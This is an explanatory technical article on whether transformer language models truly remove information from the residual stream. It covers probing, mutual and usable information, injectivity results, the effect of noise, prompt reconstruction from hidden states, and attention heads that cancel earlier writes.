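# Testing whether information is truly removed from the residual stream

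## What it means to remove information from the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and the network uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The residual stream is the current state of a token's vector as it passes through the layers. Each token position has its own residual stream, with several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

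Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, often find that a property of the text is easy to read from the residual stream at one layer and hard to read a few layers later. They may then say that the model has removed the information, which can mean at least four different things. An experiment that supports one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

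### The stream and its updates

Each layer of a standard transformer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several heads, which copy information from other token positions to the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, through a large set of simple nonlinear units, or neurons. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds a vector of its own, a write:

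h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the state of the stream as it enters layer l, a(l) is what the attention block adds to the stream, and m(l) is what the MLP block adds, given h(l) + a(l) as its input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll this equation back to the embedding, the vector a token starts with, so the state at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added up to that point.

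Addition is the only operation in that sum, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) concludes that information, once added, "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it", where a subspace is some subset of the directions available in the vector. The paper also gives a reason why deletion might help. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have written into the same space. The paper reports only hints that some neurons and heads clear dimensions that earlier layers had filled.

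A component reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of learned weights, which gives weighted sums of its coordinates. Most current models normalise the vector first. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common procedures. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Interpretability papers usually leave normalisation out of their equations, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. The usual justification is that, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a linear map with one overall rescaling, and the neighbouring weights can absorb the linear part.

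Rescaling matters for questions about removal because it can weaken a write that no component has changed. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of length 1, and over the next ten layers other writes double the root mean square of the stream. After normalisation, a late layer receives the original write at half its former strength.

### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input, such as the current word's part of speech or the current token's identity. A direction is a vector in the space of the residual stream. A model may store a feature along a direction v, for example by adding +v for nouns and −v for verbs. A later component whose weights align with v then recovers the feature from a single weighted sum. A model may also spread a feature over several directions, or store it in a way that no single weighted sum can recover.

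The word "feature" is used in different ways. Barez and colleagues use it for a geometric structure inside the model that both predicts a property and affects behaviour. Under that definition, a property that is readable but has no effect is not a feature. Tests for removal have to determine whether a readable property has an effect, so it is safer to use "feature" only for the property itself.

Inspecting the coordinates one by one seldom helps. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Researchers therefore train a separate predictor, called a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a classifier that maps a model's intermediate representations to some property. Without changing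 the model, researchers run many texts through it, save the stream at a chosen layer, and label each saved vector with the correct value of the feature. They then train the probe on some of these labelled vectors and score it on the rest.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. A nonlinear probe, often a small MLP, can also combine coordinates in ways that a weighted sum cannot, such as multiplying them. Linear probes matter because the model's own components begin by taking weighted sums, so a later component could in principle pick up in one step anything a linear probe can read. But the model's MLP blocks are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use a feature that no linear probe can detect. Belinkov notes that researchers have often taken a low probe score to show that a property is absent from the representation,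 or at least not usable.

### Four claims behind one word

Consider the statement that layer 12 of some model removes part of speech.

A claim that information has been removed may mean that the state vector no longer determines the feature. Inputs that differ only in part of speech then lead to identical vectors, and nothing that reads the vector, however powerful, can tell them apart. Suppose the state has two independent coordinates (p, q), where p is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. If a component writes exactly (−p, 0), the state becomes (0, q), which carries no information about part of speech. Removal is complete when the states have the same distribution for every value of the feature, as they do here. If the distributions differ, the state may no longer determine the feature but still give some evidence about it.

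More often, the evidence supports only the claim that no probe of a stated class can predict the feature at a stated noise level. If the write above were (−0.999p, 0) instead, the first coordinate would be +0.001 or −0.001, and its sign would still give the part of speech with certainty. But if the probe's reading of that coordinate included random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible guess would be right about 50.04 percent of the time, and it would take millions of examples to distinguish that from a coin toss. Restricting the form of the probe can also hide a feature, even without noise.

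A third possible claim is that the feature's contribution to the stream has shrunk. Researchers often measure this by projecting the stream onto the vector that some component wrote. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* reports this measurement for one layer 0 attention head in gelu-4l, a four-layer model. The median projection over 300 prompts was about 1 after the head's write and about 0 after the attention block of layer 2. The paper gives two possible explanations. Later heads may have removed the head's output from the stream completely, or the output may have moved to another subspace. The projection alone can't distinguish between them. If a layer writes −p into the first coordinate and +p into a third, the projection onto the first drops to zero, but the feature is exactly as readable as before. Without noise, shrinkage alone doesn't make a feature harder to probe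 either. If the contribution falls to a tenth of its size, the probe just needs a weight ten times as large.

Finally, "removed" may mean that the model no longer uses the feature, so that changing it in the stream would change neither later computation nor the output. This can be true even when the feature is still in the stream at full strength. If every later weight matrix gives the first coordinate a weight of zero, then the prediction will be the same whether p is +1 or −1 in the last layer (RMSNorm does not change this, since both values have the same square). Trained models do seem to carry properties they don't use. Belinkov recounts an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.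 *What do your logits know?* (2026) likewise says that probing measures the availability of information and not its causal use. To establish use, one has to intervene, for instance by erasing the feature and observing the effect on the output, a method known as amnesic probing.

If a feature is completely removed from the state, no probe can read it there and no later component can take it from that vector. The reverse does not follow. In each of the examples, the probe fails, the contribution shrinks or later components stop using the feature, but the state still determines it. Even complete removal applies to only one token position, because each position has its own stream. A feature that is gone from one position may survive at an earlier one, and an attention head in a later layer can copy it back from there. A claim of removal therefore has to specify the position, the layer and the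 sense of "removal".

### Mutual information and usable information

Information theory makes the difference between the state and its readers exact. Let X be the state of the stream and Y the feature, both random because the input text is. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at the state, in bits; a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the state is known. Shannon's mutual information is the difference:

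I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The state determines the feature when H(Y|X) is zero, and removal is complete when I(X;Y) is zero.

Applying a function t to a variable X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. This is the data-processing inequality, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A function can lose the distinction between two states by mapping them to the same result, but it cannot create a distinction, because it maps each state to only one result. An MLP block computes its write from the vector at a single position, so it cannot increase the mutual information between that vector and a feature. An attention block can, because it brings in information from other positions. For attention, the inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together.

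Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should aim to estimate mutual information. A probe's average error, in bits, is never lower than the true conditional entropy, so subtracting that error from H(Y) gives a lower bound on I(X;Y). A better probe gives a tighter bound. A failed probe therefore shows little on its own, because the mutual information may lie anywhere above the bound.

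The same paper proves that the vectors BERT (an early transformer language model) computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Pimentel and colleagues considered this condition mild, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts almost surely give different states in trained models too. If the condition holds, the mutual information between a sentence's syntax and its full set of vectors stays at its maximum through every layer. It therefore doesn't reflect the changes that probes detect, which makes it a poor measure of removal.

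In practice, probe estimates depart from this ideal and sometimes reverse the order that theory predicts. Pimentel and colleagues compared how well part of speech can be predicted from multilingual BERT and from fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information as fastText's. But the estimated information was higher for fastText in six of eleven languages, though only very slightly in one of them. For Turkish, 0.36 of the original 3.03 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the necessary functions from finite data, and they conclude that the field needs a definition of how easy a feature is to extract.

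Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply something close to one. They replace the all-powerful reader of Shannon's theory with a stated family of predictors, V. The conditional V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees the state, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve when it sees nothing. Usable information, or V-information, is again the difference:

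I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applies the definition to probes and treats the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the model stores the feature. To show why the definition is needed, the paper describes a code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary integer. The integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors for the sentence, but it is far less useful in practice.

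Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA under a known public key. With unlimited computing power, one could derive the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a realistic language classifier can extract almost nothing about the topic from the encrypted text and a good deal from the plain text. Decryption adds no information about the topic; it carries out a step that the classifier can't. Transformer layers can similarly put a feature into a form that a probe can use. They can also put it into a form that the probe can't use, which reduces usable information without changing mutual information.

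### A worked example: the product code

Let the state have two independent coordinates, x1 and x2, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let the feature be their product, z = x1·x2, which is +1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ. Both values of z are equally likely, so H(z) is 1 bit. The state determines z completely, so the mutual information between the state and z is also 1 bit. But neither coordinate alone gives any information about z.

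A linear probe computes a score s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and assigns the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to z = +1. Its error on one example is log2(1 + e^(−zs)) bits. The error is small when zs is large, meaning that the score is far from zero and has the correct sign. The four states are equally likely:

| x1 | x2 | z | zs for the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | w1 + w2 + b |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −w1 + w2 − b |
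| −1 | +1 | −1 | w1 − w2 − b |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −w1 − w2 + b |

The last column sums to zero for any weights, so the average of zs is zero. Since the error is a convex function of zs (its graph curves upward), the average error is at least the error at zs = 0, which is log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A probe with all its weights at zero always predicts 50 percent and has an average error of exactly 1 bit. So for linear probes, H_V(z|X) = 1, H_V(z) = 1, and the usable information is 0 bits.

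If the probe can multiply the coordinates, it can use the score s = c·x1·x2. Then zs equals c in all four states, and the error is log2(1 + e^(−c)), which is 0.45 bits for c = 1, about 0.01 bits for c = 5, and approaches zero as c grows. For this family of probes, H_V(z|X) is therefore 0 and the usable information is 1 bit, which is all of the mutual information.

The result for linear probes depends on scoring them by their probabilities. The score s = x1 + x2 − 1 is positive only when both coordinates are +1, and as a yes-or-no rule it classifies three of the four states correctly. Read as a probability, the same score has an average error of 1.44 bits, which is worse than the constant guess, because it gives the wrong answer a high probability in the fourth state. So the claim that no linear probe can read the feature is incomplete without the scoring method.

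An MLP block can make this feature linearly readable with two neurons. One neuron outputs x1 + x2 when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −x1 − x2. Their sum is 2 when the coordinates agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives z, which the block writes into an empty third coordinate. If a later layer adds −z to that coordinate, it resets the coordinate to zero. The mutual information between the residual stream and z is 1 bit throughout, and any subsequent layer with the same two neurons could write z back. But a researcher who trained linear probes before the block, after it, and after the later layer would find 0 bits, then 1 bit, then 0 bits, and might well report that the model had computed the feature and deleted it.

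## Why exact deletion is rare and how noise changes the answer

Layers add to the residual stream, so a layer could remove a feature completely by writing its exact negative. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., October 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that ordinary training almost surely never produces a decoder-only transformer that loses the difference between two prompts in this way. With probability one, the map from prompts to final-layer states at the last position is injective, meaning that different prompts give different states. The theorem uses the last position because each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so only the last sees the whole prompt.

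### The injectivity theorem

The proof concerns the settings of the model's weights θ for which two fixed prompts, s and s', have the same last state. It starts from the fact that the model's components are real-analytic, meaning that near any point each one equals a convergent power series. This is true of polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, and of LayerNorm if it adds a small positive constant before dividing. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so the last state r(s; θ) is a real-analytic function of the weights.

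A real-analytic function cannot be zero throughout one region and nonzero elsewhere. The squared distance between the two states, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s'; θ)‖², is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a line on a plane has no area.

A single neuron with one weight w shows why the activation function matters. Let the neuron output SiLU(wx), where SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u)), and compare the inputs x = 1 and x = 2. The two outputs are equal only at w = 0 and at w = −ln(1 + √2), about −0.88. With ReLU, which outputs u when u is positive and zero otherwise, they are equal for every w ≤ 0, half of all possible weights.

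To show that h is not zero for all weights, it is enough to find one choice of weights where it is nonzero. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, some weights reduce the last state to the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can be set to attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy that token to the last position. So each pair of prompts collides only for a set of weights with measure zero. With a finite vocabulary and a finite context length, there are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, therefore have probability zero of making any two prompts collide.

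Training could still move the weights to values where collisions occur. A step of gradient descent maps θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size, and some maps of this form squeeze a whole region into a point. For a single weight with L(θ) = θ²/2 and η = 1, every starting value goes to exactly 0 in one step because the derivative of the update, 1 − η, is zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the corresponding quantity for a transformer, the determinant of the update's Jacobian matrix, is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Away from that set, an update can stretch and bend a region of weight space but can't flatten it. After any finite number of steps, the weights still have a continuous distribution, so the probability of a collision is still zero. The proof allows any choice of training batches and requires step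 sizes between 0 and 1.

Claims about deletion usually concern a middle layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the last position's state at each layer. At any given layer, either some pair of prompts produces the same state whatever the weights are, or this happens only for a set of weights of measure zero. The extension also covers smooth optimisers such as Adam.

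### What falls outside the proof

The proof assumes analytic activations, random initialization from a continuous distribution, and exact arithmetic. Most current models meet the condition on activations. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 model families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, and found GELU, SiLU or a gated variant in all of them. The proof doesn't cover ReLU models, but they don't necessarily have collisions, because the residual stream carries the incoming vector past each block regardless of what the neurons output. One can also build collisions by hand by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings, since swapping one for the other then never changes the state.

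The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, which no real model uses. Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so the possible weights form a finite grid, and von Strauss acknowledges that every update on such a grid is singular in the strict sense. Clipping and low-precision training updates also break the assumptions. The theorem sets no minimum distance between states, so the states for two prompts could differ by only 10^(−30) and still satisfy it. The distance between states in real models has to be measured experimentally.

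### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons per model. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 10^(−6) and found none at any layer. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
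| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Another comparison in the paper gives a last-layer minimum of 1.274 for Llama and 1.136 for Mistral, so the exact values are uncertain. But even the smallest entry in the table is a thousand times the threshold. The closest pairs were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only by a few newlines at the end.

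Random prompts may miss the hard cases, so the paper also took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, again without a collision. In a test more directly relevant to deletion, the paper placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages, each 50 tokens long, before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word is "dog" regardless of the passage, so a model could discard the passage without hurting its prediction. The closest last-layer states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama.

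In the Llama-3 and Qwen models that von Strauss measured, these distances grow with depth, but the state vectors also get longer. The separation divided by the average vector length stays roughly constant, so the growth does not mean that later states are easier to tell apart.

Whether rounding causes collisions depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, but its states can still take finely spaced values. Von Strauss rounded the states themselves, for prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. No two states were identical at the original 16-bit precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

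Rounding can't merge any two states in a set if the step size δ is less than m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between two states in the set and d is the number of coordinates. This is because two states that round to the same grid point differ by at most δ in each coordinate, so they are at most δ√d apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64. The 4-bit grid had only 16 levels to span the full range of values at a layer, so a few very large coordinates were enough to make the step too coarse.

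### Rebuilding a prompt from its states

If no two prompts share a state, each state identifies its prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the states at all of the prompt's positions in one layer. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another until the computed state matches the observed one. Once the first token is known, the state at position 2 depends only on the second token, so SIPIT repeats the search there and then at each later position. It needs at most T·|V| trials for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|. In practice, it uses the gradient of the mismatch to choose which tokens to try first.

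On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, compared with about 3,900 seconds for trying tokens in random order. Recovery remains exact with some error in the states, as long as the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states that two candidate tokens would produce there.

A less direct search fails more often, but it recovers more prompts when given more optimisation steps and candidate tokens. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also used the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small at all positions, but they optimised a continuous vector in place of the unknown token, then tested the nearest real tokens and chose one. On ten-token prompts from the C4 web corpus, they recovered 66.9 percent exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and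 97.5 percent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. A fast setting with 600 steps and 100 candidates recovered 35 percent on C4 and 10 percent on Wikipedia.

The errors were mainly on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of these tokens are so close together that a tiny error in the optimised vector makes the method pick the wrong token. The information was still present, since the SIPIT code recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods, while their most accurate setting recovered 96.

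Both methods use the states at all positions. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoder networks to do this for small Llama and Qwen models. The decoders identified about 35 percent of the tokens in 16-token inputs. For 512-token inputs they identified only 5 to 6 percent, barely more than the 4.67 percent that decoders reached for a smaller, untrained transformer.

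The method can work, since decoders could recover a third of the tokens at the same length when Badger trained transformers to reproduce their input. Badger concludes that embeddings from ordinary language models contain relatively little input information, but accepts that these models are almost always one-to-one on a finite set of texts. Both claims can be true if the first is about usable information and the second is about whether the state determines the input.

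### Why a projection leaves the states distinct

Wherever the theorem applies, the last state determines every property that the prompt determines, such as its language or its third token. One can in principle find the prompt that produced the state and compute the property from it. So a layer that seems to have deleted the prompt's language has at most made it hard to read from the state. The same is true of the state at an earlier position and the text up to that point.

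Deliberate erasure usually leaves the states distinct too. Suppose an experimenter projects out a unit vector u, replacing each state x with x − (u·x)u. Two states x_i and x_j become equal only if their difference x_i − x_j is an exact multiple of u. If the experimenter removes k directions, the difference must lie entirely in their span. A set of 100,000 prompts has about 5 billion pairwise differences, but each lies along a single line in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a direction fitted to averages over many examples would match one only by coincidence. Erasers such as LEACE, which make a feature unreadable to linear probes, also change only a few dimensions and so leave the states distinct for the same reason.

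In a small example, two nouns have states (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.2), and two verbs have states (−1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.5). Projecting out the first coordinate leaves 0.3 and −0.2 for the nouns and 0.1 and 0.5 for the verbs. A threshold can no longer separate the two groups, so a linear probe can't classify all four words correctly. But the four numbers are still different, so a lookup table could. The table can't classify a fifth word, which is why a probe's score on held-out data can fall to chance even when every state in the sample remains unique.

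A projection merges states that differ only along the direction it removes, as in the earlier example with coordinates (p, q). But real prompts that differ in a word's part of speech nearly always differ in other ways too.

### A construction that deletes exactly

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, hand-design transformers whose layers delete values exactly. They study looped transformers, which repeat the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. Values left over from one pass would interfere with the next, so the layers have to clear them. In a seven-layer construction for dividing small integers, the seventh layer only clears leftover values.

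An MLP layer deletes a vector φ of length 1 from a reserved set of coordinates by reading φ and writing −φ, which leaves exactly zero. The vector must have length 1 because normalisation removes its length before the layer reads it. If the coordinates held 3φ, the layer would still read φ and write −φ, leaving 2φ. For vectors of other lengths, Merrill and Sabharwal use a copy of the layer that made the original write, with the sign of its output flipped. The copy reads the same input as the original, so it computes the same write δ and adds −δ.

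Unlike standard models, the construction has a mask in each layer that selects which coordinates the layer reads, attention that goes only to the highest-scoring tokens, and weights that the designers set to exact rational numbers. It also uses ReLU, but the subtraction does not depend on it. A pair of ReLU or SiLU neurons can pass a value through exactly, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x and SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x.

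This is compatible with the injectivity theorem. A sign-flipped copy can delete δ only if the original layer's input is still in the stream, so the state still determines δ, and it can be recomputed from that input. Subtracting φ directly may destroy information if no other coordinate carries it, but only when the layer's total gain is exactly −1. With a gain of −0.999, a thousandth of φ remains. Weights that give exactly −1 form a set of measure zero, so training from a random start would not reach them in exact arithmetic. It could come very close, though, which may be enough in a noisy system.

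### How noise turns attenuation into deletion

Suppose the stream stores a binary feature as +a or −a, with equal probability, and whatever reads it receives that value plus Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best rule is to guess from the sign of the reading. The guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds a in the opposite direction, so the accuracy is

P(correct) = Φ(a/σ)

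where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Now let a later layer cancel part of a feature that starts with a = 1:

| Share cancelled | Remaining a | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at σ = 0.01 | Accuracy at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 84.1% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 100% | 84.1% | 54.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 100% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

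At σ = 0.1, cancelling 99 percent of the feature means the noisy reading predicts it only slightly better than chance. The mutual information between the reading and the feature falls from 1 bit to about 0.49 bits when the accuracy is 84.1 percent, and to about 0.007 bits when it is 54.0 percent. The mutual information reaches zero only if a = 0, which means the feature is cancelled completely.

Accuracy depends only on the ratio a/σ, so where the noise enters matters. If a layer shrinks the feature and the noise by the same factor, accuracy stays the same. Cancellation lowers accuracy only when there is noise that it does not also shrink, such as rounding error or the writes of later layers.

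Redundancy can make a feature recoverable despite noise. Suppose 100 coordinates each hold ±0.01, all with the same sign, and each has independent noise with σ = 0.1. A probe that reads one coordinate identifies the sign correctly 54.0 percent of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the signal at 0.01 but reduces the noise to 0.01, which raises accuracy to 84.1 percent. A measurement along one direction can therefore make a feature look deleted when a probe on the full vector would still find it.

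### Choosing a noise level

With enough noise, any feature looks deleted, so σ needs a justification, such as the precision of the number format. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that stores about two to three significant decimal digits. Neighbouring bf16 numbers lie 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128, so 100 + 0.1 rounds to 100. Subtracting 100 then gives 0, while (100 − 100) + 0.1 gives 0.1. Willison (2025) notes that in floating-point arithmetic generally, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

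If we treat the rounding error as random, its standard deviation is the spacing between adjacent bf16 values divided by √12. That is about 0.002 for a coordinate near 1 and 0.14 for a coordinate near 100, so σ = 0.1 may be realistic for a feature stored in a very large coordinate but far too high for one stored elsewhere. Even in a very large coordinate, rounding does not erase copies of the feature in other coordinates, and von Strauss found no identical states in bf16.

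Interference from other features can justify a higher noise level. A model can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly, but a component that reads along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. If 41 other features of size 1 are active with random signs, they add noise to the reading with a standard deviation of √41/64, or about 0.1. This noise exists only for a component with fixed weights, because the other features are also in the stream and a new probe may learn to subtract them. Interference can therefore support the claim that a particular later component can't read the feature, but not the claim that no probe can.

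An experimenter can also choose the noise level by measuring how much noise the model tolerates. The experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the stream at the chosen layer, raises σ step by step, and records how far the next-token probabilities move from their original values. The noise level is the largest σ that keeps this change below a preset limit. The argument is that if noise of this size barely affects the model's output, a difference too small to stand out from it is unlikely to affect the output either.

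A test that spreads noise over thousands of dimensions can fail if the model is much more sensitive along the feature's direction than along most others, because only a small part of the noise lies along any one direction. The experimenter therefore has to perturb the feature's direction separately. If moving the feature by only 0.01 changes the output, a remnant of that size still matters, even if much larger noise in other directions has little effect.

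## Finding components that cancel earlier writes

Ordinary training almost never produces exact cancellation, but a component that cancels most of a feature can still hide it from anything that reads the stream with some noise. The search for erasure therefore starts with heads and neurons that read an earlier layer's output and write roughly its negative.

### Signs of cancellation in the weights

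In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reported hints in trained weights that some model components delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons had input and output weights with a very negative cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and had large negative eigenvalues in the matrix that turns what they read into what they write. Elhage and colleagues suggested that these neurons and heads might do "memory management".

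A head multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix W_V, takes a weighted average across positions, and multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O. If it attends only to the current token, it adds W_O W_V x to the state x (leaving normalisation aside). The matrix W_O W_V only rescales an eigenvector v, so W_O W_V v = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. If the state is v, the head changes it to (1 + λ)v. An eigenvalue of −1 cancels v completely, −0.5 halves it, and −2 reverses its sign without changing its size. A head that attends to other tokens subtracts vectors read from other positions, which may be unrelated to the vector at the current position.

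Negative eigenvalues are weak evidence on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. They also warn, in discussing heads that copy tokens, that the signs describe only average behaviour, because eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. For example, a head whose matrix has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1) can strengthen a direction even though both eigenvalues are −1, the value expected for complete erasure. If the state is (1, 1), the head writes (3, −1), and the new state (4, 0) has twice the old projection onto (1, 1).

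A neuron with opposed weights may also cancel less than it seems to. Suppose a ReLU neuron has input weights v and output weights −v, where v has length 1, and the stream stores a feature as +v or −v. The neuron is active only for +v, which it cancels. The stream then holds either 0 or −v, which a linear probe can still tell apart. Elhage and colleagues similarly noted that these mechanisms may delete information only in some cases.

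They expected deletion because many components compete for limited space in the stream. An experiment with toy models suggests that limited space may not be enough to cause it. *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to make a small transformer discard information about a coin once that information no longer helped with prediction. The post reports a way to do this, but narrowing the residual stream alone did not work, probably because the attention layer could recompute the information from earlier tokens.

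### The projection ratio

Weights indicate what a component could cancel. Whether it does so depends on what the stream contains when the model runs. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* measures this with the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is one component's write, and a is either the state of the stream or another component's write. The ratio is 1 if a contains b at full strength, 0 if a is perpendicular to b, and −1 if a contains −b.

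The ratios of individual writes add up to the ratio of their sum, so we can calculate how much each component contributed to a cancellation. Suppose an early head writes b = (2, 0) and the stream later holds (2, 3), which has a ratio of 1. Two later heads then write (−1.2, 1) and (−0.6, 0), which have ratios of −0.6 and −0.3. The stream is now (0.2, 4), and its ratio is 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1. This calculation ignores the second coordinate, so it would miss a copy of the feature that the first of the two later heads wrote there.

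The formula divides by the length of b, not the length of the stream, so the ratio does not fall when the stream's norm grows. The cosine between the stream and b does fall, so it can drop even when no later component has altered the write.

Opposing writes can also build up over several layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes this in models that combine full and linear attention. An MLP block can write a very large vector just before a full-attention layer reads the stream. Let P be the sum of the positive projections of later writes onto that vector's direction, and C the total size of the negative ones. If C − P stays below a certain threshold, the vector is still large when the next full-attention layer reads the stream. Otherwise it appears only as a brief spike. According to the paper, a model can learn to cancel such a vector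 after one use even when keeping it would improve later retrieval, so a cancellation does not imply that the information was no longer useful.

### Six heads that cancel an earlier head

The most detailed example of learned cancellation comes from gelu-4l, the four-layer model mentioned earlier. It has eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and it was trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* tracked the output of every head and MLP block through the stream. The clearest case was head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2), the earlier example of shrinkage. The projection ratio of its output was still near 1 at the end of layer 1 but only 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2.

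The study then computed the ratio of each later component's write to L0H2's output. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios. The median ratio for their combined write was −0.907, meaning they removed 90.7 percent of L0H2's output. In a quarter of cases the six heads subtracted at least 112.8 percent, reversing the output's sign, and in another quarter they left at least 30 percent in place. An earlier version of the study attributes most of this variation to the token's position in the text rather than to the prompt. Even the 9 percent or so that typically remained would be enough to identify a feature if the noise were low.

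The six heads could produce a negative ratio without responding to L0H2. They might write the same vector on every input, or react to something else in the stream, and happen to oppose L0H2's output. To test this, the study blocked the direct path from L0H2 to these heads. It subtracted L0H2's output only from the vectors that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values, so the heads attended to the same tokens as before and L0H2's output stayed in the stream.

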